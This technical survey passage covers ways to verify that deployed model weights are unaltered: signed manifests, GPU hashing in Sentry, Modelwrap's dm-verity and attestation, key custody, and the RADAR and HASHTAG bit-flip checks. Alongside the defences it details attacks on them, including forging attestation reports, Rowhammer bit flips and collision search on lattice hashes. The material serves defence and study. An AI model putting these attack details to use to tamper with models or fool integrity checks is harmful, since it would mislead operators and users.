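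- the root role states which keys the other roles may use, and its own keys stay offline;
- the targets role lists the files and their hashes;
- the snapshot role gives the current version of these lists, with a number that only goes up;
- the timestamp role signs short-lived statements that the snapshot is still current.

Only the timestamp key has to be on an internet-connected machine. An attacker who steals it can't change a hash, and a user's software will reject a snapshot numbered lower than the last one it accepted. An attacker without the key can't serve an old snapshot for long, because the last timestamp statement expires.

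The model-signing library uses TUF to keep Sigstore's trusted keys up to date, but not to identify the current version of a model. Until publishers use TUF for that too, a user can run the library's command for computing a single digest of a whole model, record the digest of the approved version, and reject any model with a different one. With this rule, the user will also reject new versions until somebody learns of them from a trusted source and updates the record.

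## Hashing weights on the graphics processor with Sentry

A signed manifest gives operators a reference value they can trust, but they have to hash the whole model to use it. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) argue in *Sentry* that operators should check a model every time before use, not just once after the download, because an insider can alter it while it is in storage. They cite an intern at ByteDance, the company that owns TikTok, who sabotaged its internal models. To make frequent checks of large models practical, they moved the hashing from the computer's main processor (CPU) to its graphics processor (GPU), the chip that usually runs the model.

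### The time needed to hash 100 GB

At 2 GB per second, hashing a 100 GB model takes 50 seconds. Gan and Ghodsi found that their CPU took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights that they list at 8,623 MB. At that speed, about 0.33 GB per second, a 100 GB model would take five minutes.

The 26 seconds are for SHA3, according to Gan and Ghodsi's slides. SHA-256 is faster on modern Intel and AMD processors, which have special instructions for it. The Eclectic Light Company's *Intel Macs can be much slower computing SHA-256 hashes* (2025) compared several Macs on files of up to 10 GB and found that those with Apple's own chips were much faster than the Intel models.

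*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) says that a CPU can take several minutes to compute the SHA-256 hash of a 100 GB model. It also estimates that hashing 10,000 models of 50 GB each would take 50 to 100 hours, which works out to only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB.

Even a one-minute delay matters to a company that starts extra servers when demand rises, since a new server shouldn't answer anyone until the check has finished. If each check takes five minutes, checking a running model every ten minutes would take up half of a processor core's time.

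### Weights that bypass the main processor

Normally, a computer reads weights from disk into main memory and then copies them to GPU memory. If the CPU hashes the copy in main memory, an attacker can still alter the weights on their way to the GPU or after they arrive.

NVIDIA's GPUDirect technology moves data from a disk or a network card into graphics memory without passing through main memory. This saves time, but the CPU never holds the bytes it would need to hash. The operator could have the CPU read the file separately, but this would check a different copy and give up much of the time saved. Sentry instead hashes the weights in graphics memory, after they arrive and before the model runs. It then checks the publisher's signature and compares its hash with the signed digest.

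Gan and Ghodsi built Sentry to work with GPUDirect but tested it in a compatibility mode that still passes data through main memory, so they didn't measure the direct route.

Sentry's model digest covers only the weights, so the tokenizer, configuration and computation graph need a separate check, such as file hashes in a signed manifest.

### Hashing many blocks at once with a Merkle tree

A GPU can't speed up an ordinary SHA-256 hash of one file much, because SHA-256 processes the data 64 bytes at a time and each step needs the result of the one before. Hashing 100 GB takes about 1.6 billion steps in a fixed order, while a GPU gets its speed from doing thousands of things at once.

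A Merkle tree removes most of this waiting. The software cuts the weights into blocks, hashes each block independently, and then hashes the digests in pairs until one is left. For four blocks with digests h₁ to h₄, the final value, called the root, is:

root = H( H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄) )

The symbol ‖ means that one value directly follows the other. Changing a block changes its digest and every value above it, up to the root.

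Sentry's blocks are 8,192 bytes by default, and each GPU thread hashes one block. A 100 GB model has about 12 million blocks, which take 24 rounds of pairing to reduce to a single root. The pairing adds less than 1% to the amount of data hashed, because each pair of 32-byte digests is much smaller than a block.

The root differs from the SHA-256 digest of the same file, so users can't compare it with the digest Hugging Face displays. The publisher has to compute and sign a root using the same method and block size. Sentry's signed statement therefore includes the hashing method along with the digest.

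Sentry can also sign on the GPU, which takes about 9 milliseconds for a single digest. To do this, it copies the publisher's private key into graphics memory, where the key must also be protected. A publisher could avoid that by computing the digest on the GPU and signing it elsewhere, since the digest is only a few dozen bytes long.

### Adding digests with a lattice hash

Sentry's other method, the lattice hash, adds the blocks' digests together instead of hashing them in pairs. Each digest is 64 bytes, which Sentry treats as 32 16-bit numbers. It adds up the first numbers of all the digests, then the second numbers, and so on, keeping only the remainder of each sum after division by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. For example, 40,000 + 30,000 gives 4,464.

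Addition gives the same result in any order, so the GPU can add digests as soon as they are ready. But an attacker could exploit this by swapping two blocks, because h(B₁) + h(B₂) = h(B₂) + h(B₁). The weights would be in the wrong places and the model would behave differently, yet the total would stay the same. Sentry prevents this by putting each block's position in front of its data before hashing:

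L = h(1 ‖ B₁) + h(2 ‖ B₂) + … + h(n ‖ Bₙ)  (mod 2¹⁶, for each of the 32 numbers)

Swapping blocks B₁ and B₂ changes the total because the sum then contains h(1 ‖ B₂) and h(2 ‖ B₁), which are unrelated to the original digests. The position numbers are unnecessary in a Merkle tree because H(h₁ ‖ h₂) already differs from H(h₂ ‖ h₁).

Gan and Ghodsi write that Sentry uses the block's index as its position, but their printed procedure for hashing layer by layer uses the layer's index. Software that followed the printed procedure would not detect a swap of two full blocks within the same layer.

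The lattice hash also lets software update the digest of a large set of data after a known change without rehashing all of it. Facebook's *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* (2019) describes using it for databases that receive frequent updates. To replace one row, the software subtracts the old row's digest from the total and adds the new one. A publisher who retrains a few layers of a model can do the same with the layers' digests. This doesn't help a user looking for tampering, who doesn't know which blocks to check and has to hash them all.

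Facebook's version produces 16,384 bits, while Sentry's produces only 512. The length matters because an attacker can make small changes to many blocks and search for a combination whose digests add up to the original total. For AdHash, a related method that also adds digests, *Elliptic Curve Multiset Hash* (2016) gives 1,600 bits as the length for 80-bit security, meaning that an attack takes about 2⁸⁰ steps, and 4,096 bits for 128-bit security. Both figures fit a simple rule for a total of n bits:

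security in bits ≈ 2√n

For Sentry's 512 bits, the rule gives an exponent of about 45. If the rule carries over, an attacker who could adjust around a million blocks would need roughly 2⁴⁵ (35 trillion) steps, which is feasible with a few modern GPUs. This attack doesn't work against the Merkle tree, which doesn't add digests, so the tree is the safer choice for weights.

Sentry also uses the lattice hash to check training data, which training software usually shuffles. It keeps a running total as the data arrive in batches, and can compare that total with the signed one only after the last batch, when the model has already trained on the data. Sentry can check weights before the model runs, because they are all in memory by then.

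### Three ways to read the weights

PyTorch, a machine-learning library, stores each layer of a model in its own block of graphics memory, and the blocks may be scattered. Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways to handle this.

| Layout | What Sentry does | Extra memory for GPT2-XL | Speed | Digests produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalesced | Copies all layers into one continuous area, then hashes it | 8,623 MB | Slightly slower than in-place | One for the model |
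| Per-layer | Hashes each layer separately, then combines the results | 54 MB | Usually the slowest | One for each layer and one for the model |
| In-place | Hashes the layers where they are, using a table of their addresses | 54 MB | Usually the fastest | One for the model |

The coalesced layout needs enough memory for a second copy of the model, so on the 48 GB card that Gan and Ghodsi mainly used, it couldn't handle a model larger than 24 GB.

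Hashing time in the per-layer layout depends more on the number of layers than on the model's size. ResNet152, an image-recognition model with 60 million weights spread over 932 layers, took longer to hash this way than VGG19, which has 2.4 times as many weights but only 38 layers. With the lattice hash, Sentry adds the small layers' digests while it is still working on the large ones, which made the per-layer layout 5% to 41% faster.

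In return, per-layer digests let an operator see which layer fails the check, and let a company that retrained only the last few layers show that the others stayed the same. For ResNet152, the signed statement grows from 558 bytes to 294 KB, which is still tiny compared with the model.

### Measured speedups

Gan and Ghodsi ran Sentry on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation GPU and compared it with ordinary hashing on a 64-core AMD processor. They tested five models, from ResNet152 up to GPT2-XL. With the Merkle tree and the in-place layout, the GPU was 11 (GPT2 with SHA-256) to 269 (GPT2-XL with SHA3) times faster.

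The gain with SHA-256 was smaller because the CPU already computes it quickly. Across all layouts and models, the A6000 was 1.1 to 30 times faster than the CPU. An A100, a data-centre GPU, reached a 52-fold speedup on GPT2-XL. The lattice hash showed the largest gain, up to 500 times, but Sigstore doesn't support it, so the researchers had to write the CPU version themselves.

Scaling these results up to 100 GB gives a rough idea of what they would mean for a larger model:

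| Method | Speed | Time for 100 GB | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA3 on the CPU | 0.33 GB/s | About 5 minutes | Scaled up from GPT2-XL |
| SHA-256 on the CPU | 1.4–2.8 GB/s | 36–72 seconds | Spoczynski and Melara's estimate |
| SHA3 Merkle tree on the GPU | 89 GB/s | About 1.1 seconds | Scaled up from GPT2-XL |

Nobody measured the last figure directly. A 100 GB model doesn't fit on one A6000, so an operator would have to split it across at least three. The time doesn't include loading the weights, which the operator has to do anyway.

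Some of the GPU's speedup over the CPU comes from the Merkle tree rather than from the GPU itself. The CPU hashed the data in one long sequence, which only one of its 64 cores can work on at a time. It would also have been much faster if all its cores had hashed separate blocks of a Merkle tree.

Four different NVIDIA GPUs produced identical digests. Hashing uses whole numbers, so there is no rounding, unlike with the activations that TOPLOC compares.

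### Intel's design and its loader

Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, propose a similar system for Intel's GPUs. It computes SHA-256 and SHA-384 hashes and can combine them in a Merkle tree. They also describe a loader for PyTorch that raises an error and refuses to return the model if verification fails. As printed in the paper, the loader works like this:

1. It reads the model file into main memory.
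2. It sends the data to the GPU, which computes a SHA-384 hash.
3. It marks the model as verified.
4. If the user supplied signature keys, it checks the signatures and updates that mark.
5. If the mark says the check failed, it stops with an error.
6. Otherwise, it reads the file from disk again and loads it into main memory.

Without signature keys, the loader doesn't compare the hash with anything and accepts any file it can hash. Even with keys, it reads the file twice, which leaves a time-of-check gap. The paper aims to close this gap by verifying and running the model on the same chip.

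Models larger than the GPU's memory raise the same difficulty. Spoczynski and Melara propose loading these models one piece at a time, hashing each piece, and freeing its memory for the next. The GPU then has to load each piece again to run the model, and the second copy could differ from the one it hashed.

The Sentry paper also suggests reusing earlier results for layers that haven't changed, so that repeated checks would take less computation. But it warns that a stored result becomes outdated if someone alters the weights afterwards. Software that trusts the stored result won't detect the change.

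The speeds in the paper are claims and projections. Its section on performance results has a heading but no text, and a later section describes how the system scales without giving any times. Spoczynski and Melara say that Sentry cuts verification of a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, and elsewhere claim that it takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte. The second figure can't include moving the data to the GPU, because at the connection speed they give, 32 GB per second, one gigabyte would take about 31 milliseconds to arrive.

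Hardware attestation is also a projection because it depends on TDX Connect, which the paper lists as future hardware. TDX Connect is an Intel technology that extends a protected area of the CPU to other devices.

Some of this work is moving towards general use. OpenSSF's *gpu-hashlib* is a library for hashing models on GPUs and for generating and verifying the manifests that publishers sign. Sigstore handles the signing. The library's code for Intel GPUs is complete, but its NVIDIA code is a placeholder, and the project has no published release. NVIDIA's own GPU cryptography library, *cuPQC*, includes hashing functions.

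### Changes after the hash, and a GPU that can't be trusted

Hashing in graphics memory removes the gap between checking the weights and moving them to the GPU. It also makes repeated checks practical. If a check of 100 GB takes 1.1 seconds, running one every ten minutes uses about 0.2% of the GPU's time, although the model may have to pause or slow down during each check.

An attacker or a memory fault can still change the weights between checks, for example by flipping a bit. Gan and Ghodsi limit their claim to tampering that happens before the weights reach graphics memory. With a check every ten minutes, a server could give altered answers for almost ten minutes before anyone noticed.

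Sentry also relies on the user's own system being secure. An attacker who controls the driver, the software through which programs operate the GPU, could make it report the expected digest for any weights. A compromised GPU could do the same. A valid signature from the publisher wouldn't help, because the false result comes from the machine doing the comparison.

Gan and Ghodsi suggest combining Sentry with confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates a program from the rest of the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how recent NVIDIA chips encrypt the connection between CPU and GPU and produce an attestation that a remote user can check before trusting the machine. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that the weights are still unencrypted in the GPU's main memory. The chip controls which programs can reach them but doesn't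 protect the stored bits.

An attestation of the software may not identify the weights, so *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) also hashes the weights inside the protected area and signs the hash. It does this once, at startup, and includes the same hash in the signed record of every later answer. Each record therefore shows which weights the machine loaded at startup, and the user has to rely on the hardware to have kept them unchanged since.

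## Checking every disk read and proving it to a remote user with Modelwrap

Customers of a remote service can't hash the weights that produced the answers they receive. A digest that the provider reports proves as little as one from an INTELLECT-2 worker. Researchers first looked for better evidence in the model's answers, and later in reports signed by the hardware.

### Test inputs that react to changed weights

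*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) considers a customer who uploads an image-recognition model to a cloud provider and keeps a copy. Before uploading it, the customer prepares a few test images and records the model's answers, then later sends the same images to the service. A different answer means the weights have changed.

Ordinary images work poorly for this, since a model with a trojan classifies them correctly. He and colleagues therefore alter each test image so that the output depends as strongly as possible on the weights. They measure this sensitivity as:

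S(x) = ‖∂f(W, x) / ∂W‖²

Here f(W, x) is the model's output for the input x, and the derivative measures how much the output changes when a weight changes slightly. Their software starts from an ordinary image and adjusts its pixels in small steps to increase S. It keeps the altered image close to the original so that the provider doesn't recognise it as a test.

In the five-weight model described earlier, the output is the sum of each weight times its input. The derivative for each weight is therefore its input, and S is the sum of the squared inputs. If the first input is zero, the test can't detect a change to the first weight. Similarly, when a neuron (one of the small computing units in a large network) outputs zero, the weights that multiply its output have no effect, so the test can't detect changes to them. He and colleagues therefore choose a set of images that together activate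 as many neurons as possible.

In their experiments, a few images were enough to detect altered weights, even when the service returned only its top answer. One image exposed a trojan in a face-recognition model 94.1% of the time, and three exposed it every time. For a traffic-sign model retrained to misread stop signs, two test images detected the change in 99.97% of trials, compared with 10.6% for two ordinary images. Compression was harder to detect. When the researchers cut a model's weights from 32 bits to 8, one image detected the change only half the time, and ten detected it 99.96% of the time.

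The models were small by today's standards, and He and colleagues tuned the images only to the last layer's weights, because every attack they knew of changed that layer. They reported no false alarms, but that result depends on the model always giving the same answer to the same input. Language-model services often choose words partly at random, and the rounding differences that TOPLOC tolerates can also change an answer. Legitimate updates set off the alarm too, so the customer has to prepare new images after each one.

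The customer can run the test only once the service is answering queries, so the test can't stop an altered model from going into service. A provider who recognised the test images could also answer them with an unaltered copy of the model. He et al. didn't try to verify how the provider runs the model, and suggested secure hardware for that. Later schemes use such hardware to check the weights as well.

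### A report signed before the weights arrive

The hardware can run a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the chip encrypts and isolates from the server's operator. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes how such a machine proves what it is running. The chip hashes the software the machine starts with and signs a report containing this hash, called the measurement. A remote user checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the measurement with the expected one. Several users can check the same report without trusting each other or the operator.

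The weights are usually missing from this measurement, because the machine loads them from disk after it has started. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells access to models on such machines, built Modelwrap to cover them. The measurement includes the Merkle root of the model's files and the code that checks every block against that root. The process has six steps:

1. Modelwrap downloads one exact version of a model from Hugging Face and compares the files with the site's checksums.
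2. It packs the weights and configuration into a read-only disk image. The layout is fixed, so anyone who repeats the process gets the same image.
3. It divides the image into 4 KB blocks and builds a Merkle tree over them. The root is 32 bytes long, and Tinfoil publishes it.
4. Tinfoil passes the root to the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, as a start-up setting. The chip includes these settings in the measurement.
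5. When the software that runs the model reads the weights, a Linux feature called dm-verity checks each block against the root before releasing it.
6. The user's software checks the signed report and compares the root with the public record.

Android phones have used dm-verity since 2013 to detect changes to their system files. It works inside the kernel, so Tinfoil can run the inference program vLLM without modifying it. vLLM reads files as usual and gets either the correct data or an error.

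### The tree for a 140 GB model

Tinfoil uses a 140 GB model as its example. A block of 4,096 bytes can hold 128 digests of 32 bytes, so each block in the tree covers 128 blocks in the level below. Dividing by 128 and rounding up at each level gives the size of the whole tree:

| Level | What it holds | Blocks of 4,096 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The model's files | 34,179,688 |
| 1 | Digests of the data blocks | 267,029 |
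| 2 | Digests of the level 1 blocks | 2,087 |
| 3 | Digests of the level 2 blocks | 17 |
| 4 | Digests of the level 3 blocks | 1 |

The root is the digest of the single block at level 4. The four levels of digests take up about 1.1 GB, or 0.79% of the model's size. This share hardly depends on the size of the model, because the levels add up to:

1/128 + 1/128² + 1/128³ + … = 1/127 ≈ 0.79%

Tinfoil measured about 0.8% for models ranging from 549 MB to 554 GB, which agrees with the calculation.

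To check one data block, the kernel computes at most five digests, one for the block and one at each level above it. A tree that combined digests in pairs, like Sentry's, would have 26 levels for the same model.

### What happens when someone alters one block

Suppose an attacker who controls the disk flips one bit in data block 5,000,000, about 20 GB into the image. When vLLM tries to read that part of the file, dm-verity hashes the block and compares the result with the stored digest, which is entry 64 in block 39,062 of level 1 (counting from zero). The digests differ, so the kernel returns an error and vLLM never receives the altered bytes. A server normally loads all its weights before it accepts requests, so a single bad block keeps it from starting.

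The attacker can also write the new digest into the tree, which is on the same disk. But that changes block 39,062, whose digest then no longer matches entry 22 in block 305 of level 2. Correcting that entry causes a mismatch at level 3, and correcting level 3 causes one at level 4. If the attacker corrects level 4, the digest of level 4 no longer matches the root, which the kernel received at start-up and doesn't read from this disk.

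Modelwrap blocks a change to the disk alone for every user. But the operator could also restart the machine with a new root that matches the altered weights. The model would then load and run normally, but the signed report would contain a different measurement, and the user's software should refuse to send requests to the machine. Users who don't check the report would get answers from the altered model.

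### Reads after start-up, and weights in memory

The chip measures the kernel, which rejects any block that doesn't match, and the root that the kernel uses for comparison. The chip may sign its report before it has processed any weights, but the report also covers later reads without a new measurement, because the kernel applies the same check to every block it reads as long as it keeps running unmodified. An attacker who took over the running kernel through a software flaw could disable the check without changing the start-up measurement.

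Checking each block during the read also closes the time-of-check gap between verifying a signed model and loading it, because with dm-verity the kernel hashes the same copy of the block that it then gives to the program. Tinfoil designed Modelwrap for a host that might change the disk in that gap. *PAL*M* (2026), an academic attestation design for large models, also assumes the attacker can alter the disk.

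The guarantee ends once the server has copied the weights into the GPU's memory, because dm-verity then has no further reads to check. It won't detect a bit flip in the GPU's memory, the kind of change SILK checks for. *PAL*M* also points out that a GPU isn't automatically part of the protected machine, so the virtual machine has to obtain a separate attestation from the GPU before relying on it.

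dm-verity makes a model slower to load but doesn't slow down its answers, because it doesn't act during inference. Tinfoil found that loading from a fast disk took about 80% longer, so a model that normally loads in one minute would take about 1 minute 48 seconds. It expects some improvement from Linux 6.19, which it says makes such reads roughly 35% faster. Building the image took about 4 minutes for a 183 GB model and 13 minutes for a 554 GB one, and the provider has to do it only once per version. These timings are Tinfoil's own, but the code is public, so others can repeat them.

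### What the user's comparison establishes

For a public model, anyone can download the same version from Hugging Face, run Modelwrap and compare the resulting root with the one in the report. Few customers will download 140 GB for this, but a single outsider who does and publishes the result can expose a false root. A match shows that the server reads the same files as that version on Hugging Face. As with any plain hash, it doesn't show who made the files.

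Companies can also use Modelwrap for weights they keep secret. Their customers can see that the root is the same as it was last month, which rules out a silent switch to a compressed version. But customers can't rebuild the root, so they have to trust the company about which model it belongs to.

The comparison also depends on the user's connection ending at the machine that produced the report. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented an attacker from diverting the connection so that the user's software checked a genuine server and then sent its data to a different one. The flaw affected Meta's Private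 Processing system for WhatsApp, among others.

### Withholding the key with the Weight Custody Manifest

The Weight Custody Manifest, which OPAQUE released in September 2026, also relies on attestation, but mainly for the benefit of the company that made the model. The model's maker gives a customer encrypted weights to run on the customer's own servers and sets conditions for decrypting them. Pogorelec describes how a server gets the key:

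1. The server asks a key broker, a service that holds the decryption key, for a random value that it can use only once.
2. The server's processor, and its GPU if the conditions require it, produce attestations that include this value. An old report therefore won't work.
3. The broker checks the signatures, the measurement and whether anyone has revoked the approval.
4. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the key so that only that server can open it. If anything differs, it sends no key.

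A server that fails the broker's check has only encrypted data, so it has no model to run. With Modelwrap, a server whose measurement is wrong can still run a model and answer anyone who doesn't check. The manifest moves the decision to the broker, which decides once for all users. But a new server can't start while the broker is unavailable, and users have to trust the broker to apply the conditions. The two approaches can be combined. Tinfoil says customers with private weights can encrypt the Modelwrap disk and release the key only to a machine that has passed attestation.

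OPAQUE says it tested the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies. Outsiders can run a public set of 91 tests, but according to Pogorelec, these only check the protocol's logic. They don't include the cryptographic check of the GPU, so a company that passes all 91 still has to test the hardware it plans to use.

### Forged reports

Modelwrap and the manifest both fail if an attacker can forge the hardware's report. A forged report could list the right kernel and root while the machine ran without dm-verity and used any weights. It could also cause a key broker to release the key to an unprotected server. Researchers have forged such reports several times since 2025.

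Most of these attacks require physical access to the server so that the attacker can attach a small device to the memory. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* explains that two attacks from autumn 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on older DDR4 memory. Soon afterwards, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that a third attack works on the DDR5 memory in current servers. With less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted a key from a fully updated Intel machine and used it to sign reports for machines with no protection. This allowed them to get software for accessing a language model to pass NVIDIA's attestation while it ran outside the protected environment.

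In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed how to forge the measurement itself on Intel's current system, so that a machine running an attacker's software passed as one running trusted software. The attacker needs parts that cost $159, one brief visit to the server and control of its ordinary software. The paper suggests that a data-centre employee or someone in the supply chain could get that access, or that a government could compel it.

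Some attacks use only software and need no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that ETH Zurich researchers forged AMD's attestation reports this way with a 100% success rate. AMD issued firmware updates. In September 2026, *Mior* described another such attack through the Infinity Fabric, which also produces valid reports for a false machine.

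The chip makers treat physical attacks differently from software flaws. After TEE.fail, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that such attacks are out of scope for its products, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said AMD planned no mitigations for the same reason. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies responded similarly to DDRop, and adds that a simple software patch isn't feasible. Intel recommended a stronger memory-protection mode in response to the 2025 DDR4 attacks, but De Meulemeester and colleagues found that an attacker can still forge the measurement of their own machine in that mode. AMD did provide fixes for at least one other physical attack as an extra precaution, and lists them in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

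The academic designs *PAL*M* and *KNOX* also leave physical attacks out of scope. That is reasonable if the user trusts the data centre and fears only outsiders or other customers. But Tinfoil presents Modelwrap as a way to avoid trusting the provider about which model it runs, and a provider that owns its servers can open them at any time. The manifest has the same problem, because the customer it is meant to restrain may own the hardware.

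Chuang and colleagues therefore recommend that users accept reports only from chips known to be in a secure place. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, explains why this is difficult. An ordinary report shows that the chip is genuine, but not who has it. Microsoft's cloud adds a signature showing that the machine is in its data centres. At the time of the post, Google's cloud offered no equivalent for its standard confidential machines, and Intel had published a format that any operators could use to vouch for their chips but had not yet released the tools. Even with such a signature, users would have to trust the operator to guard the servers against intruders and its own staff.

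## Checking weights already in memory with RADAR and HASHTAG

Modelwrap checks each block when the server reads it from disk. The server may then run for weeks on the copy in memory, and that copy can change even if no program writes to it. RADAR and HASHTAG, published by separate research groups in 2021, check the weights repeatedly while the model runs. Both groups tested their schemes on small image-recognition models, and later work on language models has undermined some of their assumptions.

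### Bit flips and the Rowhammer effect

DRAM, the usual kind of computer memory, stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. The charge leaks, so the memory has to restore it many times a second. If a cell loses too much charge before then, its bit flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. This can happen by accident, but an attacker can also cause it. The cells lie in rows, and activating one row many times in quick succession drains charge from the rows beside it. Engineers call this the Rowhammer effect. An attacker can use it to flip bits in someone else's data while accessing only their own.

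Researchers have used Rowhammer for over a decade to flip bits in the memory of ordinary computers. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on a separate graphics card. They found only eight flips on an NVIDIA A6000, but one was enough to cut the accuracy of ResNet50, an image-recognition model, from 80.26% to 0.08%. That flip changed the bit with the most influence on a weight's size, turning a small number into a huge one. Two other flips changed the weights' low-order digits and barely affected accuracy.

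A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards, compared with 16 per gigabyte in the first attack. NVIDIA had recommended error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits. With error correction on, the researchers still caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000, and each one made the card unusable until it was reset. More rarely, several flips together produced wrong data that the card accepted as correct. According to OSG (2026), which advises operators of shared research computers, NVIDIA's updated guidance still recommends turning error correction on but warns against treating it as a complete defence. The attack caused no flips on the cards the researchers tested with HBM, the memory used in many data-centre GPUs, or on newer GDDR6 cards.

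A single bit flip can ruin a large language model, even one with billions of weights. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) cut Qwen3-8B's score on a multiple-choice exam from 70% to zero by changing one bit. An operator would soon notice that. *TFL* (2026) describes a less obvious attack, in which four bit flips made the same model name William Henry Harrison as the first US president and Chimborazo as the highest mountain, while it still solved 81% of a set of school mathematics problems.

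### Two bits for each group of weights in RADAR

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, began by studying which bits an attacker would choose. They ran the strongest attack known at the time 100 times on each of two models, flipping ten bits each time. On ResNet-20, it always chose the top bit of an 8-bit weight, and on ResNet-18 it did so 91% of the time. Flipping the top bit changes a weight by exactly 128, so they designed a check for changes of that size:

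1. Before the model goes into use, the software divides each layer's weights into groups.
2. It adds up the weights in each group to get a sum M.
3. It keeps two bits of information about the sum, S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2 and S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2. The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod 2" gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one.
4. It stores these bits in memory on the processor chip, which Li and colleagues assume the attacker can't reach.
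5. Whenever the processor fetches weights from main memory, it recomputes the two bits and compares them before using the weights.

A single top-bit flip changes M by 128, which always changes S_B. Two flips in the same direction change M by 256, which always changes S_A. If one flip adds 128 and another in the same group subtracts 128, M stays the same and the check misses both.

Li and colleagues added two secrets to prevent this. The first is a mask, a random 16-bit key for each layer that determines which weights the software adds and which it subtracts. The second is the spacing used for interleaving, which forms each group from weights that lie far apart in the layer.

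### Two changes that cancel

Suppose a layer has the eight weights 5, −3, 12, −7, 9, −20, 4 and 6. An attacker flips the top bit of each of the first two. In the usual format for signed numbers, this subtracts 128 from a positive weight and adds 128 to a negative one, so 5 becomes −123 and −3 becomes 125. The software splits the weights into groups of four and applies the mask +, −, −, + to each group.

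| Check | Sum before | Sum after | S_A S_B before | S_A S_B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of weights 1–4 | 7 | 7 | 00 | 00 |
| Masked sum of weights 1–4 | −11 | −267 | 11 | 01 |
| Masked and interleaved, weights 1, 3, 5, 7 | −12 | −140 | 11 | 10 |
| Masked and interleaved, weights 2, 4, 6, 8 | 30 | 158 | 00 | 01 |

The plain sum does not detect the attack. The mask reveals it because the software now subtracts the second weight, so the two changes add up to −256. Interleaving puts the two weights in different groups, so each group contains a single flip, which S_B always detects.

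The mask alone would have worked only half the time, because the changes to the first two weights would still have cancelled if it had given both the same sign. The mask can also make two flips in the same direction cancel, which the plain sum would have caught. It still helps because an attacker who doesn't know the key can't tell which pairs are safe to flip. When an attacker in Li and colleagues' tests added ten opposite flips to hide the original ten, detection fell sharply without interleaving but stayed about the same with it.

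### RADAR's results and its blind spot

| | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights per group | 8 | 512 |
| Accuracy before the attack | 90.15% | 69.79% |
| Accuracy after ten flips | 18.01% | 0.18% |
| Flips detected, on average | More than 9.5 of 10 | 9.6 of 10 |
| Storage | 8.2 KB | 5.6 KB |
| Added running time | 5.27% | 1.83% |
| Accuracy after RADAR's repair | 81.07% | 60.69% |

The times come from a simulated processor. A cyclic redundancy check, a standard method for detecting transmission errors, would have needed 36.4 KB for ResNet-18 and added almost 10% to its running time.

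When RADAR finds a mismatch, it sets every weight in the group to zero and lets the model continue. Most weights are already close to zero, so this does much less harm than the flipped bit. The altered weight is never used in the computation, but the model now differs from the original, and on ResNet-18 it is nine percentage points less accurate. Li and colleagues mention stopping the system or fetching a clean copy as slower alternatives.

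RADAR often misses changes to lower bits. The stored bits change only if M crosses a multiple of 128, and a flip in the lowest bit changes M by only 1. If the sums are evenly spread, such a flip changes the stored bits in 1 of 128 cases, while a flip in the second-highest bit, which changes M by 64, does so in half. Li and colleagues found that an attacker needs about 30 flips of the second-highest bit to do as much damage to ResNet-20 as ten flips of the top bit, and they suggest adding a third signature bit to catch flips of the second-highest bit.

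They also dismissed random flips as too weak to matter, since 100 of them lowered accuracy by less than 1% in earlier tests. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) tested a far higher rate, flipping about three in every 10,000 bits of OPT-125M, a small language model. Most trials did little harm, but 26 out of 500 ruined the model. The researchers then found single bits that could ruin it when flipped alone, so an accidental flip of one of those bits could also be serious.

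### Hashing the most sensitive layers with HASHTAG

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, hash whole layers, but only the few that they expect an attacker to choose. To find these layers, they estimate how much the model's error would change if the sign of a weight p were reversed:

S(p) = (p × ∂L/∂p)²

L measures the model's error on sample images, and the derivative shows how strongly L depends on p. A layer's score is the average of its five highest values of S, because the standard attack rarely hit one layer more than about five times. The software hashes the layers with the highest scores.

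It uses the Pearson hash, which is only 8 bits long and fast on small processors. The hash depends on a table T that contains the numbers 0 to 255 in random order. For each weight x_i, the software combines x_i with the previous result and looks up the answer in T:

h_i = T[h_{i−1} ⊕ x_i]

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two numbers bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. The software reads the weights in a secret order, so an attacker who knows T still can't work out the layer's hash.

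If only one weight changes, the final hash always changes. Each number appears in T once, so different inputs give different outputs, and the difference carries through every later step. If two weights change, the second can cancel the effect of the first, but only one of its 256 possible values does this.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar attacked each of six models 50 times, flipping bits until the model did no better than guessing. The table gives the smallest number of layers they could hash and still detect every attack.

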